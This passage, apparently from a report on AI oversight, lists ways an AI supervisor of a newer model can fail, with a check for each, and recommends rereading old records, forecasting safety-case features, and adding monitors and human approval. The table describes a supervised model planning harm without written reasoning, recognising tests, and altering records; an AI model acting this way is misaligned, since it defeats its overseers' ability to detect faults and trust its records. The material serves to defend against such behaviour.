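| The supervisor can't confirm a serious fault even when someone points it out | Retest it on cases with known answers that it got wrong |
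| Other readers find serious faults in records that it passed | Have people and a newer model reread a sample of old records |
| The supervised model can plan serious harm without writing its reasoning down, and the supervisor depends on that reasoning | Measure the hardest tasks that the model can do without written working |
| The supervised model recognises the tests that justify trusting the arrangement | Compare its behaviour in tests with realistic work, and check whether it can tell them apart |
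| The supervised model has altered the records, or important parts are missing | Compare them with logs that the model can't change |

Rereading old records is especially useful because a developer can do it without already knowing the correct answers. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and old tests for this purpose. Running a new test on an old model shows what the old test missed, while running the old test on a new model helps separate a change in behaviour from a change in the test. If each new test finds more misbehaviour in the same old model, the developer hasn't yet found most of it. EleutherAI sees this pattern in Anthropic's published results.

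A developer should also know which features its safety argument depends on. UK AISI recommends that risk assessments forecast whether those features will last, so that a new model doesn't invalidate the argument without anyone noticing. For instance, a company that relies on readable reasoning should decide beforehand how much problem-solving a model could do without writing it down before that reasoning became an inadequate safeguard.

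Even when the limit is set in advance, people may disagree about whether a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When the evidence is this unclear, the developer should act as if the model has crossed the limit, at least for work where a missed fault would be hard to reverse.

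The developer can keep the old supervisor running for the faults it still catches, but should also add a stronger monitor, stop the new model from acting alone on tasks where the old supervisor has failed, and require a person to approve anything irreversible. If nobody available can judge the work on those tasks either, the developer should give them to an earlier model that the supervisor can still check, or leave them undone until better supervision is ready.
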